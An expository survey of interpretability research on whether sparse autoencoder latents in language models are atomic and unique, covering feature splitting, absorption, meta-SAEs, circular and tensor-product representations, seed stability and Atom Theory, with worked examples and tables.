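A network's arithmetic partly determines which of these it can perform. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, an idealised transformer whose precision grows with input length can do exactly the solvable finite-state tasks. By a standard result, transformers with fixed precision are limited to variables that are set once. One recurrent design cannot track parity in exact arithmetic, but the paper proves that it can if it rounds its numbers in a particular way.

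In the paper's experiments, transformers trained from scratch did not generalize to longer sequences, even on the easiest kind of task. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when variables were set once or overwritten. They got worse at the other two kinds of task as sequences grew, and their accuracy fell to almost zero on the hardest problems. The classification therefore helps predict which tasks are difficult for language models, but it does not show that the models contain flip-flops or counters.

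An engineer could build the irreducible parts into a network. *Rational Transductors* (2026) describes a network that combines attention with a recurrent component, and proves that some setting of its weights carries out the full Krohn-Rhodes cascade, with separate components for the groups and the resets. With those weights, the irreducible parts of the machine would also be parts of the network. But other weights could produce the same outputs in a different way, so the design alone does not guarantee that a trained network would contain those parts.

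## Whether the units found in language models divide further

Mathematicians can prove which parts of a finite-state machine cannot be divided further. Nobody has a similar proof for a trained language model, so researchers divide its states into units and then test whether those units divide again. Most of these tests examine latents, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

### Feature splitting

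Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same small language model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Together, the three latents cover about the same text as the original one. One responds mostly to letters in base64 and another mostly to digits. The researchers decoded the strings and found that the third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The letter and digit latents also affect the model's predictions differently. A language model reads text in tokens, chunks of one or more characters, and two digits in a row would have formed a single token. The character after a single-digit token is therefore not a digit, and the digit latent does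 much less than the letter latent to make the model predict a digit.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries merge similar ones. If they are right, latents should eventually stop splitting as dictionaries grow, and the latents at that point would be candidates for atoms. However, some latents in a larger dictionary combined several from a smaller one, so the splitting did not form a tree.

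Splitting also divides a latent into narrower cases rather than component parts. Digits in base64 are a kind of base64, just as poodles are a kind of dog, and listing more breeds doesn't explain what a dog is made of. The narrower latent may even be more complex, since its definition includes both base64 and digits.

A dictionary can keep splitting when there is nothing new to find. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes autoencoders trained to reconstruct points on a circle. Their training loss kept falling as latents were added, and levelled off only after dozens. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so covering the circle takes at least three directions. With n evenly spaced directions of length one, a point on one of them has a sparsity penalty of 1, while a point midway between two neighbours has a penalty of 1/cos(180°/n),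 which falls towards 1 as n grows.

| Latents on the circle | Largest penalty for any point |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.15 |
| 12 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

Every doubling of the dictionary's size helps a little, but less than the one before. The paper raises the concern that the latents in a large dictionary may cover common shapes more finely instead of capturing rarer features.

### Feature absorption

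A latent can also fail to respond to some tokens that fit its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a latent that seems to mean "starts with S", from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. It responds to most tokens that start with S but not to "short", which has its own latent. They call this feature absorption, because the latent for "short" has absorbed the general property.

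To test whether the model used the absorbed property, they asked it for the first letter of "short" and removed one latent at a time. Removing the "short" latent weakened the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other. They then used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, to find the direction for "starts with S". Once they had taken that direction out of the "short" latent, removing the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect on the spelling. The "short" latent therefore has a part with its own use in spelling.

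Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Whenever "short" is present, so is "starts with S". Suppose the two have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at strength 1. With two latents, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same state with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short".

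Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with a second, the first feature's latent became the sum of both, and the second feature's latent responded only when the first feature was absent.

They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, reports that the general latent sometimes responds weakly instead of not at all, while other latents supply the rest of the response. Researchers still use absorption to score dictionaries, as in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026).

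Chanin and colleagues accept some splitting. In one dictionary, they found separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and with a small l. They think that either the pair or a single "starts with L" latent could be more useful, depending on the context. That fits the view that an explanation's purpose determines its units, but absorption fits it less easily, since hardly anyone would want a category of "words that start with S, except 'short'".

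### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the hope that some dictionary would list a network's parts once and for all. They call a set of units canonical if it has these properties:

- It is unique, so there are no alternative versions of it.
- It is complete, so it includes every feature needed.
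- It is atomic, so none of its units divides into smaller ones.

Their experiments concern completeness and atomicity, while uniqueness also depends on whether separate training runs agree.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. An autoencoder's output is a sum of its latents' contributions, so they could copy a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changed. If the error falls, the latent is novel: it adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this second kind a reconstruction latent, and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of adding it alongside them.

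Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the latents were sorted by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the 768-latent dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 22 per cent higher than when it is inactive, while the larger dictionary's error is 13 per cent higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent.

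Novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but a large enough dictionary might still be complete. The error was still falling at the largest sizes, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. But the circle shows that the error can fall without the dictionary finding anything new.

The reconstruction latents are more relevant to atomicity because some of them resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they were compounds. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with the coloured shapes described earlier. A larger dictionary with a latent for each combination can represent a blue square with one latent instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours it even though it contains no new colours or shapes. Compounds can therefore form without a hierarchy like the one between "short" and "starts with S", since neither blue nor square implies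 the other.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests this on a network whose features are known in advance. Each input contains one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes", and the network stores them in two neurons, with the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes along the other. An autoencoder with four latents could represent either the four features, along the axes, or the four combinations, along the diagonals. The autoencoders mostly found the combinations, whatever the learning rate or sparsity penalty. They often did so even when three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. The researchers expect the problem to shrink when there are many colours and shapes, because each combination would be rare.

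### Whether "Einstein" has parts

To divide latents directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first autoencoder's 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE approximated each direction using a dictionary of only 2,304 meta-latents, with about four used per latent on average. These approximations accounted for 55.47 per cent of the variance in the original directions.

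The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

To check whether such lists of meta-latents make sense, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe the latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of similar size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries contain latents that combine those found in small ones.

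These results show that many latents have short, meaningful descriptions in terms of more general ones. They are weaker evidence that the network itself builds its representation of Einstein from those of "scientist" and "Germany". GPT-2 small's activations at a given layer are lists of 768 numbers, so at most 768 of the 49,152 directions can be independent, and the others must be weighted sums of those. The sums are informative only because they are short, and they leave out almost 45 per cent of the variance. The missing part could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other scientists with a connection to Germany.

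The meta-SAE is also trained only on the latents' directions, not on how the network uses them. Bricken and colleagues suggest that latents with related meanings have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's predictions. The latents for Einstein and Germany may be similar only because both make German names more likely. If so, a meta-SAE could find a "Germany" component in the Einstein latent even if the network never built its representation of Einstein from parts. The matching test cannot show whether it did, since any list of facts about Einstein would help someone pick him out.

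An intervention could provide better evidence. If a researcher changed only the German component and the model then treated Einstein as a French physicist, the model would be using that component independently of the others. The experiment on "short" is a test of this kind, so there is stronger evidence that "short" is a compound than that "Einstein" is.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and did not test the largest dictionaries. They advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

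### Training latents to resist division

If latents divide because training doesn't discourage it, a different training sum might produce latents that don't. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an autoencoder with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large at the same time as a meta-SAE with 1,800 meta-latents. The autoencoder's training sum included this penalty for each latent:

exp(−‖d − d̂‖²/σ²),

where d is the latent's direction, d̂ is the meta-SAE's attempt to rebuild it, and σ² sets how close the two must be to count as similar. The penalty is near 1 when the attempt succeeds and near 0 when it fails, so training pushes the directions away from whatever the meta-SAE can express.

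The gains were modest. The average correlation between latents fell by 7.5 per cent, but the reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent. Levinson also tested how well a language model could use descriptions of the latents to tell real examples from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

One ordinary latent responded to the word "too" in both of its senses, and the new training produced separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". However, neither new latent scored as well as the old one (0.681 and 0.174, against 0.727). With a much stronger penalty, the latents became more correlated than with no penalty. Levinson suggests that the stronger penalty forces directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data. Levinson also accepts that "Einstein" may be a good dictionary entry even though it can be divided further.

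### Units that are not single directions

Leask and colleagues looked for smaller directions inside directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, ask instead whether some units need several directions at once. They define a feature as a function that gives a point in a space of one or more dimensions for every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if someone can rotate and shift that space so that its coordinates fall into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

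- The groups are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a mixture of cases that do not overlap, and in some of those cases b is always zero. In symbols, p(a, b) = w q(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) r(a, b), where w is the share of inputs with b at zero, δ(b) holds b there, and q and r describe the two sets of cases.

For example, a feature for places might be reducible to two independent features, latitude and longitude. A feature for dog breeds that gave each breed its own direction would be a mixture, because only one breed is present at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift separates it into independent parts or shows it to be a mixture.

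Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a feature meets them. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that a and b share under any rotation. In two dimensions, the mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line. A feature is a good candidate for irreducibility if its separability index is high and its mixture index is low. These degrees matter because seven exact points on a circle would count as a mixture under the strict definition, since a line through two of them covers two sevenths of the cases.

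They searched for such features by grouping similar latents from sparse autoencoders. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2 small, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

On an ideal circle with Monday at angle zero, the days have these coordinates:

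| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The coordinates depend on each other because their squares always add up to 1. The circle also helps with arithmetic, since moving forward two days is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the same move would be two steps forward from Monday but five steps back from Sunday.

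To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 problems about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125 of the same problems. They then found the plane that best showed the circle and moved the model's state to the position of another day or month. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the problems, so that the model couldn't get the original day or month from elsewhere. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation.

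They also moved Mistral's state to points on the plane that no day occupies, and the model's answer depended on the angle. Some phrases already lie between the days. For example, "very late on Monday" is shifted towards Tuesday. GPT-2 has the circles too but solved only 8 of the 49 problems about days, so having the circles is not enough to do the arithmetic.

The interventions support treating the circle as a unit for this task, but they do not show how the models add the days. The definition of "irreducible" is purely statistical, and whether a feature meets it depends on the texts. If a model's texts mentioned only Monday and Thursday, two points would be left, and a single direction would be enough to represent them. A circle has parts, including two coordinates and many points, but it is irreducible in the sense that splitting the coordinates would separate things that vary together.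 Engels and colleagues found few other such features that they could interpret, and they do not know whether their method missed some or few exist.

### Curves and dictionaries

Later work has found many more curved representations. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smooth curves or surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, days and colours, among others. When they gradually moved the model's state from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of its answers changed gradually too. They call these shapes manifolds but say the name is partly convention and partly hope, since nobody has shown that the shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

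An autoencoder could represent such a shape compactly, with a small group of latents that are all active at every point on it. It could also give each region its own latent, as in the example of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama and found something in between, which they call dilution. Many latents covered each shape, in overlapping regions, and rebuilding a shape took far more latents than it has dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit, which recurs every ten years.

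If latents are patches of a curve, a larger dictionary can cut the same curve into smaller patches without finding new parts, and changing one latent can push the state off the curve, making the model's behaviour hard to predict. So splitting may partly be a fault of the method. Methods that divide a network's weights instead of its activations seem less prone to it.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat geometric shapes, and not only directions, as the basic units. They tried to recover the shapes from existing dictionaries by looking at which latents tend to occur together or exclude one another. They found the known shapes for temperatures and colours this way, and a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They consider the method a workaround, because many latents are part of more than one shape.

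The case for treating shapes as units is strongest where moving along the curve changes the output smoothly. But describing a year by its decade and last digit is also sensible. The experiments do not show that the curve is the only correct unit, just as the exclusive-or network gave no reason to prefer one list over the other.

### Units that combine by multiplication

A sum of directions can lose word order. If a model's state for "cats chase dogs" were simply the sum of the directions for the three words, "dogs chase cats" would have the same state. Similarly, the directions for blue, square, red and circle have the same total for a blue square beside a red circle as for a red square beside a blue circle. A dictionary with a latent for "blue square" can distinguish these scenes, so compound latents are not always redundant.

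In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, presented evidence that language models solve this problem by multiplication. They describe a sentence as a set of fillers, such as words, each with a role, such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has a vector. The tensor product of the two, written f ⊗ r, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. Their formula for the state is

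W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where W and b resize and shift the result to fit the model's activations.

Suppose that "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (1, 1). Then "cats" as subject is (1, 0, 2, 0), and "dogs" as object is (3, 3, 1, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences come to:

| Sentence | Sum of the words | Sum of the products |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (4, 3, 3, 1) |
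| dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (4, 1, 3, 2) |

McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to seven language models. In the most detailed test, they used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. For each problem, they replaced the model's activations for the input in every layer with the formula's output. With the best choice of roles, the model's accuracy fell by less than 2.4 percentage points on average, even on the worst task.

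They also edited single pieces of the state. To change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, they subtracted the product for 3 in its position and added the product for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. In other edits, they moved the word "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 types of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

Pairs such as "cats as subject" do seem to divide into fillers and roles. The alternative is that the model has a separate direction for every pair, and that multiplication is only a convenient way to write them down. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving certain pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, they might leave out the letter C in third place but include C elsewhere and other letters in third place. If every pair had an unrelated direction, the formula could place the missing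 items no better than chance, which is 1 in 6 for placing three of them correctly. It did clearly better for almost all the models and tasks, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

Sparse autoencoders can only add directions together, but they may still reconstruct such states well. Each product of a noun vector and a role vector is itself a direction, so a dictionary can have one latent per noun-role pair. The simple sentences in the study use 80 nouns, each of which can be subject or object, so a dictionary would need 160 latents, while the formula needs 80 noun vectors and 2 role vectors. The dictionary would also have no latent for a pair absent from its training data.

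The factors are also hard to find by subtraction. In the example, moving "cats" from object to subject changes the state by (0, −1, 0, −2), while moving "dogs" changes it by (0, −3, 0, −1). No single "subject" direction makes both changes. A meta-SAE that looks for shared directions could therefore fail to divide "cats as subject", making it look atomic even though it has two factors.

McCoy and colleagues chose the possible roles in advance, and a richer set of roles can imitate a simpler one, so a good fit to the formula doesn't show which roles the model uses. The formula also doesn't explain how the model computes the products. Their evidence doesn't show whether the model also represents some concepts as single directions, and they did not test whether the fillers and roles divide further.

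## Whether separate decompositions find the same units

Even if the units on a list can't be divided, other lists may be just as good, so Leask and colleagues required canonical units to be unique as well as complete and atomic. Researchers test uniqueness by decomposing the same network more than once and comparing the results.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. If latents are the features a model really has, every run should produce the same ones.

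Latents have no fixed order, so the fifth latent in one dictionary may correspond to the nine-hundredth in another. Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the items of two lists to maximize total similarity. They applied it once to the decoder's directions and once to the encoder weights that determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

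By this measure, two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42 per cent. Matching each latent with its nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same result.

A similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to be almost 46 degrees apart. That is a demanding standard in Pythia's 768 dimensions, where two random directions are usually within a few degrees of a right angle. It is lenient in two dimensions, where the two readings of the exclusive-or network would count as the same units because no pair of corresponding directions is more than 45 degrees apart.

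More runs helped only a little. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single dictionary therefore misses features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

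### How agreement depends on the method

These tests used TopK autoencoders, which keep the k strongest latents on each input and set the rest to zero, and are trained without a sparsity penalty. Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or a larger k, and rose with longer training. Agreement was higher among autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of such autoencoders, using fewer latents, had found over 90 per cent agreement on GPT-2.

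Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable. ReLU autoencoders with a similar number of active latents had 81 per cent stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but they accounted for only 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK.

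Lim, Dasari and colleagues reported a much larger effect of k on Pythia 70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives the lowest figures, under a stricter rule that requires a unique match.

| Model | Latents | What counts as agreement | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | match in one other run | 30% |
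| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | match in one other run | 42% |
| GPT-2, TopK | 16,384 | match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| GPT-2, ReLU | 16,384 | match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 81% |
| Pythia 70M, k = 64 | 8,192 | match in both other runs | 64% |
| Pythia 70M, k = 256 | 8,192 | match in both other runs | 3% |
| Gemma 3 and Llama models | 8 per dimension of the model | unique match in another run | 1.1–3.9% |

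These percentages are not directly comparable because the models, sizes and rules all differ. Many latents in the Pythia 70M dictionary with k = 256 were also hardly ever active, but only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable.

Average similarity can make two runs seem to agree more than a count of matching latents does. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and report an average score of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries. The average similarity would also be 0.80 if three quarters of the latents had counterparts with a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had partners at 0.35.

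Two runs can also learn similar dictionaries and use them differently. If a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), it can represent the state (2, 1) as 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) or as (1, 0) + (1, 1), and both use two entries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reports such a difference on Pythia 160M. The matched directions of the TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, but of the latents that were active on an input in at least one of two runs, only about 40 per cent were active in both.

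### The latents that do not recur

Unstable latents contribute less to the model's predictions than stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable latents from the reconstruction, GPT-2's predictions got much worse. Unstable latents are active less often, so they removed four times as many of them, but the effect was still much smaller. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions of them used the word "substring" 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable ones.

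Training for longer reduced the share of unstable latents, but it levelled off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. The individual directions of these latents differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not simply noise.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 known features, 80 had random directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in almost every run, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In such a case, the reproducible unit is the plane rather than any direction in it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

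In autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though a language model could still describe many of the latents well. This is good evidence that stable latents reflect something GPT-2 learned, and that a latent can have a plausible description without reflecting anything learned.

Lim and colleagues could use measurements from a single run to predict fairly well which latents would recur in other runs. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents with closer neighbours recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to be the most reliable. Matched latents were usually active on the same tokens, so the result was not just due to crowded latents having more chances of a near match.

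### Known features and random dictionaries

Comparing runs with each other can't establish whether they found the right units, or whether right units exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones.

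When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types recovered almost none, though they accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance. One of these three types matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as in real models. All four types now accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

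The first result weakens the argument based on different random seeds. A correct list existed and one method could find it, yet three others reconstructed the activations fairly well without finding it. So when autoencoders for a language model disagree, the cause may be poor training rather than the lack of a unique list.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with partly random versions. They froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder's weights in another. In a third, they let each decoder direction move but kept its similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or higher.

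| Test | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that value, so it can still learn a good deal. But a dictionary whose directions must stay close to random ones is unlikely to be the model's own list of units. If it scores about as well as a fully trained dictionary, high scores on these tests are not evidence that the trained dictionary is the right one.

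### Many algorithms in one small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations without using autoencoders. Their search of an exclusive-or network, described earlier, started from working subnetworks and labelled the neurons as logic gates. They also searched the same network in the other direction, starting from two algorithms that build exclusive-or from simpler gates and looking for groups of neurons that could act as each intermediate gate. They accepted a placement of gates onto neurons only if every interchange intervention gave the output that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such placements, with at least one for each algorithm.

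When the searches were repeated on many networks with two middle layers, the median number of labelled subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of these layers rose from two neurons to five. The median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled subnetwork, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. The true number of labelled subnetworks is higher, because the search skipped the denser ones.

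Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling significantly after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid subnetworks.

The largest counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two subnetworks count as different if they differ by a single connection, and the same algorithm is counted again when it fits other neurons. The more important result is that two different algorithms passed a causal test perfectly on the same network. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this still left more than one. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control the network, but it does matter for knowing which steps the network takes.

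### Atom Theory

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, argue that language models do have fundamental units, and that neurons and ordinary autoencoder features are not them. They call a set of directions the atoms of a collection of activation vectors if it meets these conditions:

- Every vector in the collection is a sum of atoms, each multiplied by a strength that is not negative.
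- No vector needs more than K atoms.
- The atoms are almost perpendicular, so the overlap between any two is at most a small number ε.

The overlap is not the ordinary cosine similarity. Someone could stretch a model's final activations in one direction and adjust its output weights to compensate, and no output would change. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the ordinary angles between its activations. Hu and colleagues define the overlap of atoms dᵢ and dⱼ as

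dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dⱼ,

where the matrix D has the atoms as its columns. In practice, they estimate the middle part from a large sample of activations.

They prove that if the largest overlap μ satisfies

μ < 1/(2K − 1),

then no vector is the sum of two different combinations of K or fewer atoms from the set. With K = 10, every overlap must be below 1/19, or about 0.053. This makes the description of each vector unique once someone has chosen the atoms. It does not rule out a different set of atoms.

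Their identifiability theorem concerns autoencoders that ignore any latent whose reading is below a threshold. Suppose the strengths of active atoms lie between s and t. If the encoder's weights match the atoms, an active atom reads at least s − ε(K − 1)t, since the other active atoms can lower its reading a little. An inactive atom reads at most εKt. A threshold can separate the two whenever

s > ε(2K − 1)t.

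Such an autoencoder picks out the right atoms. Hu and colleagues state that it also rebuilds each vector exactly, but that is true only if the active atoms are perpendicular. If two atoms with an overlap of 0.1 are both active at strength 1, the autoencoder assigns each a strength of 1.1, and the rebuilt vector is 10 per cent too long. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and other weights might work just as well.

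Hu and colleagues score units in two ways. R² is the proportion of the variance in the activations that the units account for. The other score, q*, shows how nearly the units meet the uniqueness condition. It is the largest fraction q for which

μ(q) < 1/(2K(q) − 1),

where μ(q) is a value that a fraction q of the overlaps do not exceed, and K(q) is the corresponding value for the number of active units. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on activations for about 20,000 names of people, places and other things.

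| Units | R² | q* |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder features | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Atoms from the new autoencoders | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Hu and colleagues call q* a measure of stability, but it measures whether the units within one dictionary can be told apart, not whether separate training runs find the same units. Two different dictionaries can both have a perfect q*. For example, one may contain the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each pair is perpendicular and gives the state (2, 1) a unique description, but the pairs have no direction in common. The near-perfect q* is therefore compatible with the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found.

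### Whether the atoms belong to the model or to the sample

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of latents and the amount of data, using activations from the first layer of Gemma 2 2B. R² was high only when there were enough latents for the amount of data, and the number needed grew as they added data. They infer that a larger set of activations contains more atoms.

The required size could grow even if the list were fixed, just as a naturalist who surveys more of a forest finds more species though the number in the forest has not changed. But it would also grow if the dictionary were only storing its examples. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one latent for each of its 20,000 names would pass both tests without explaining anything. It rebuilds every activation perfectly, so R² is 100 per cent. Only one latent is active at a time, so K is 1 and the uniqueness condition is μ < 1.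 This holds as long as no two directions coincide, so q* is also 100 per cent.

Hu and colleagues have some evidence that their atoms do more than describe the sample. A language model, with manual checks, judged them more likely than neurons or ordinary features to have a single meaning. But a latent that responds to one name also has a single meaning. A better test would be to fix the dictionary and measure R² on names that were not used to build it. If the atoms belong to the model, they should also account for those activations, and the dictionary should eventually stop needing new entries. If R² drops whenever the names change, the atoms describe the sample rather than the model.

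### Atomic features in embedding models

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* starts from the hypothesis that a fixed set of features exists and derives what autoencoders should then find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, develop the theory with computer-checked proofs. They assume that each activation is a weighted sum of at most K of M features, and that different combinations can be told apart.

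Suppose a list of M features describes every activation exactly, with at most K features active at a time. If every combination of K features occurs, with enough variation in the strengths, then any other list of the same kind that describes every activation exactly needs at least K active features on some input. If the other list has fewer than M entries, it needs at least 2K on some input. If it matches the original on both numbers, it is the same list in a different order. This theorem compares whole lists, unlike the uniqueness result in Atom Theory. It doesn't apply to the exclusive-or network, because only one of that network's states has both parts active.

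Real dictionaries are approximate and probably too small. Peng and colleagues therefore prove what they call the recovery principle. Number the features from the most common to the rarest, and let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active. A dictionary with m latents, the right number of active ones and nearly the lowest possible error contains every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M),

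where C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

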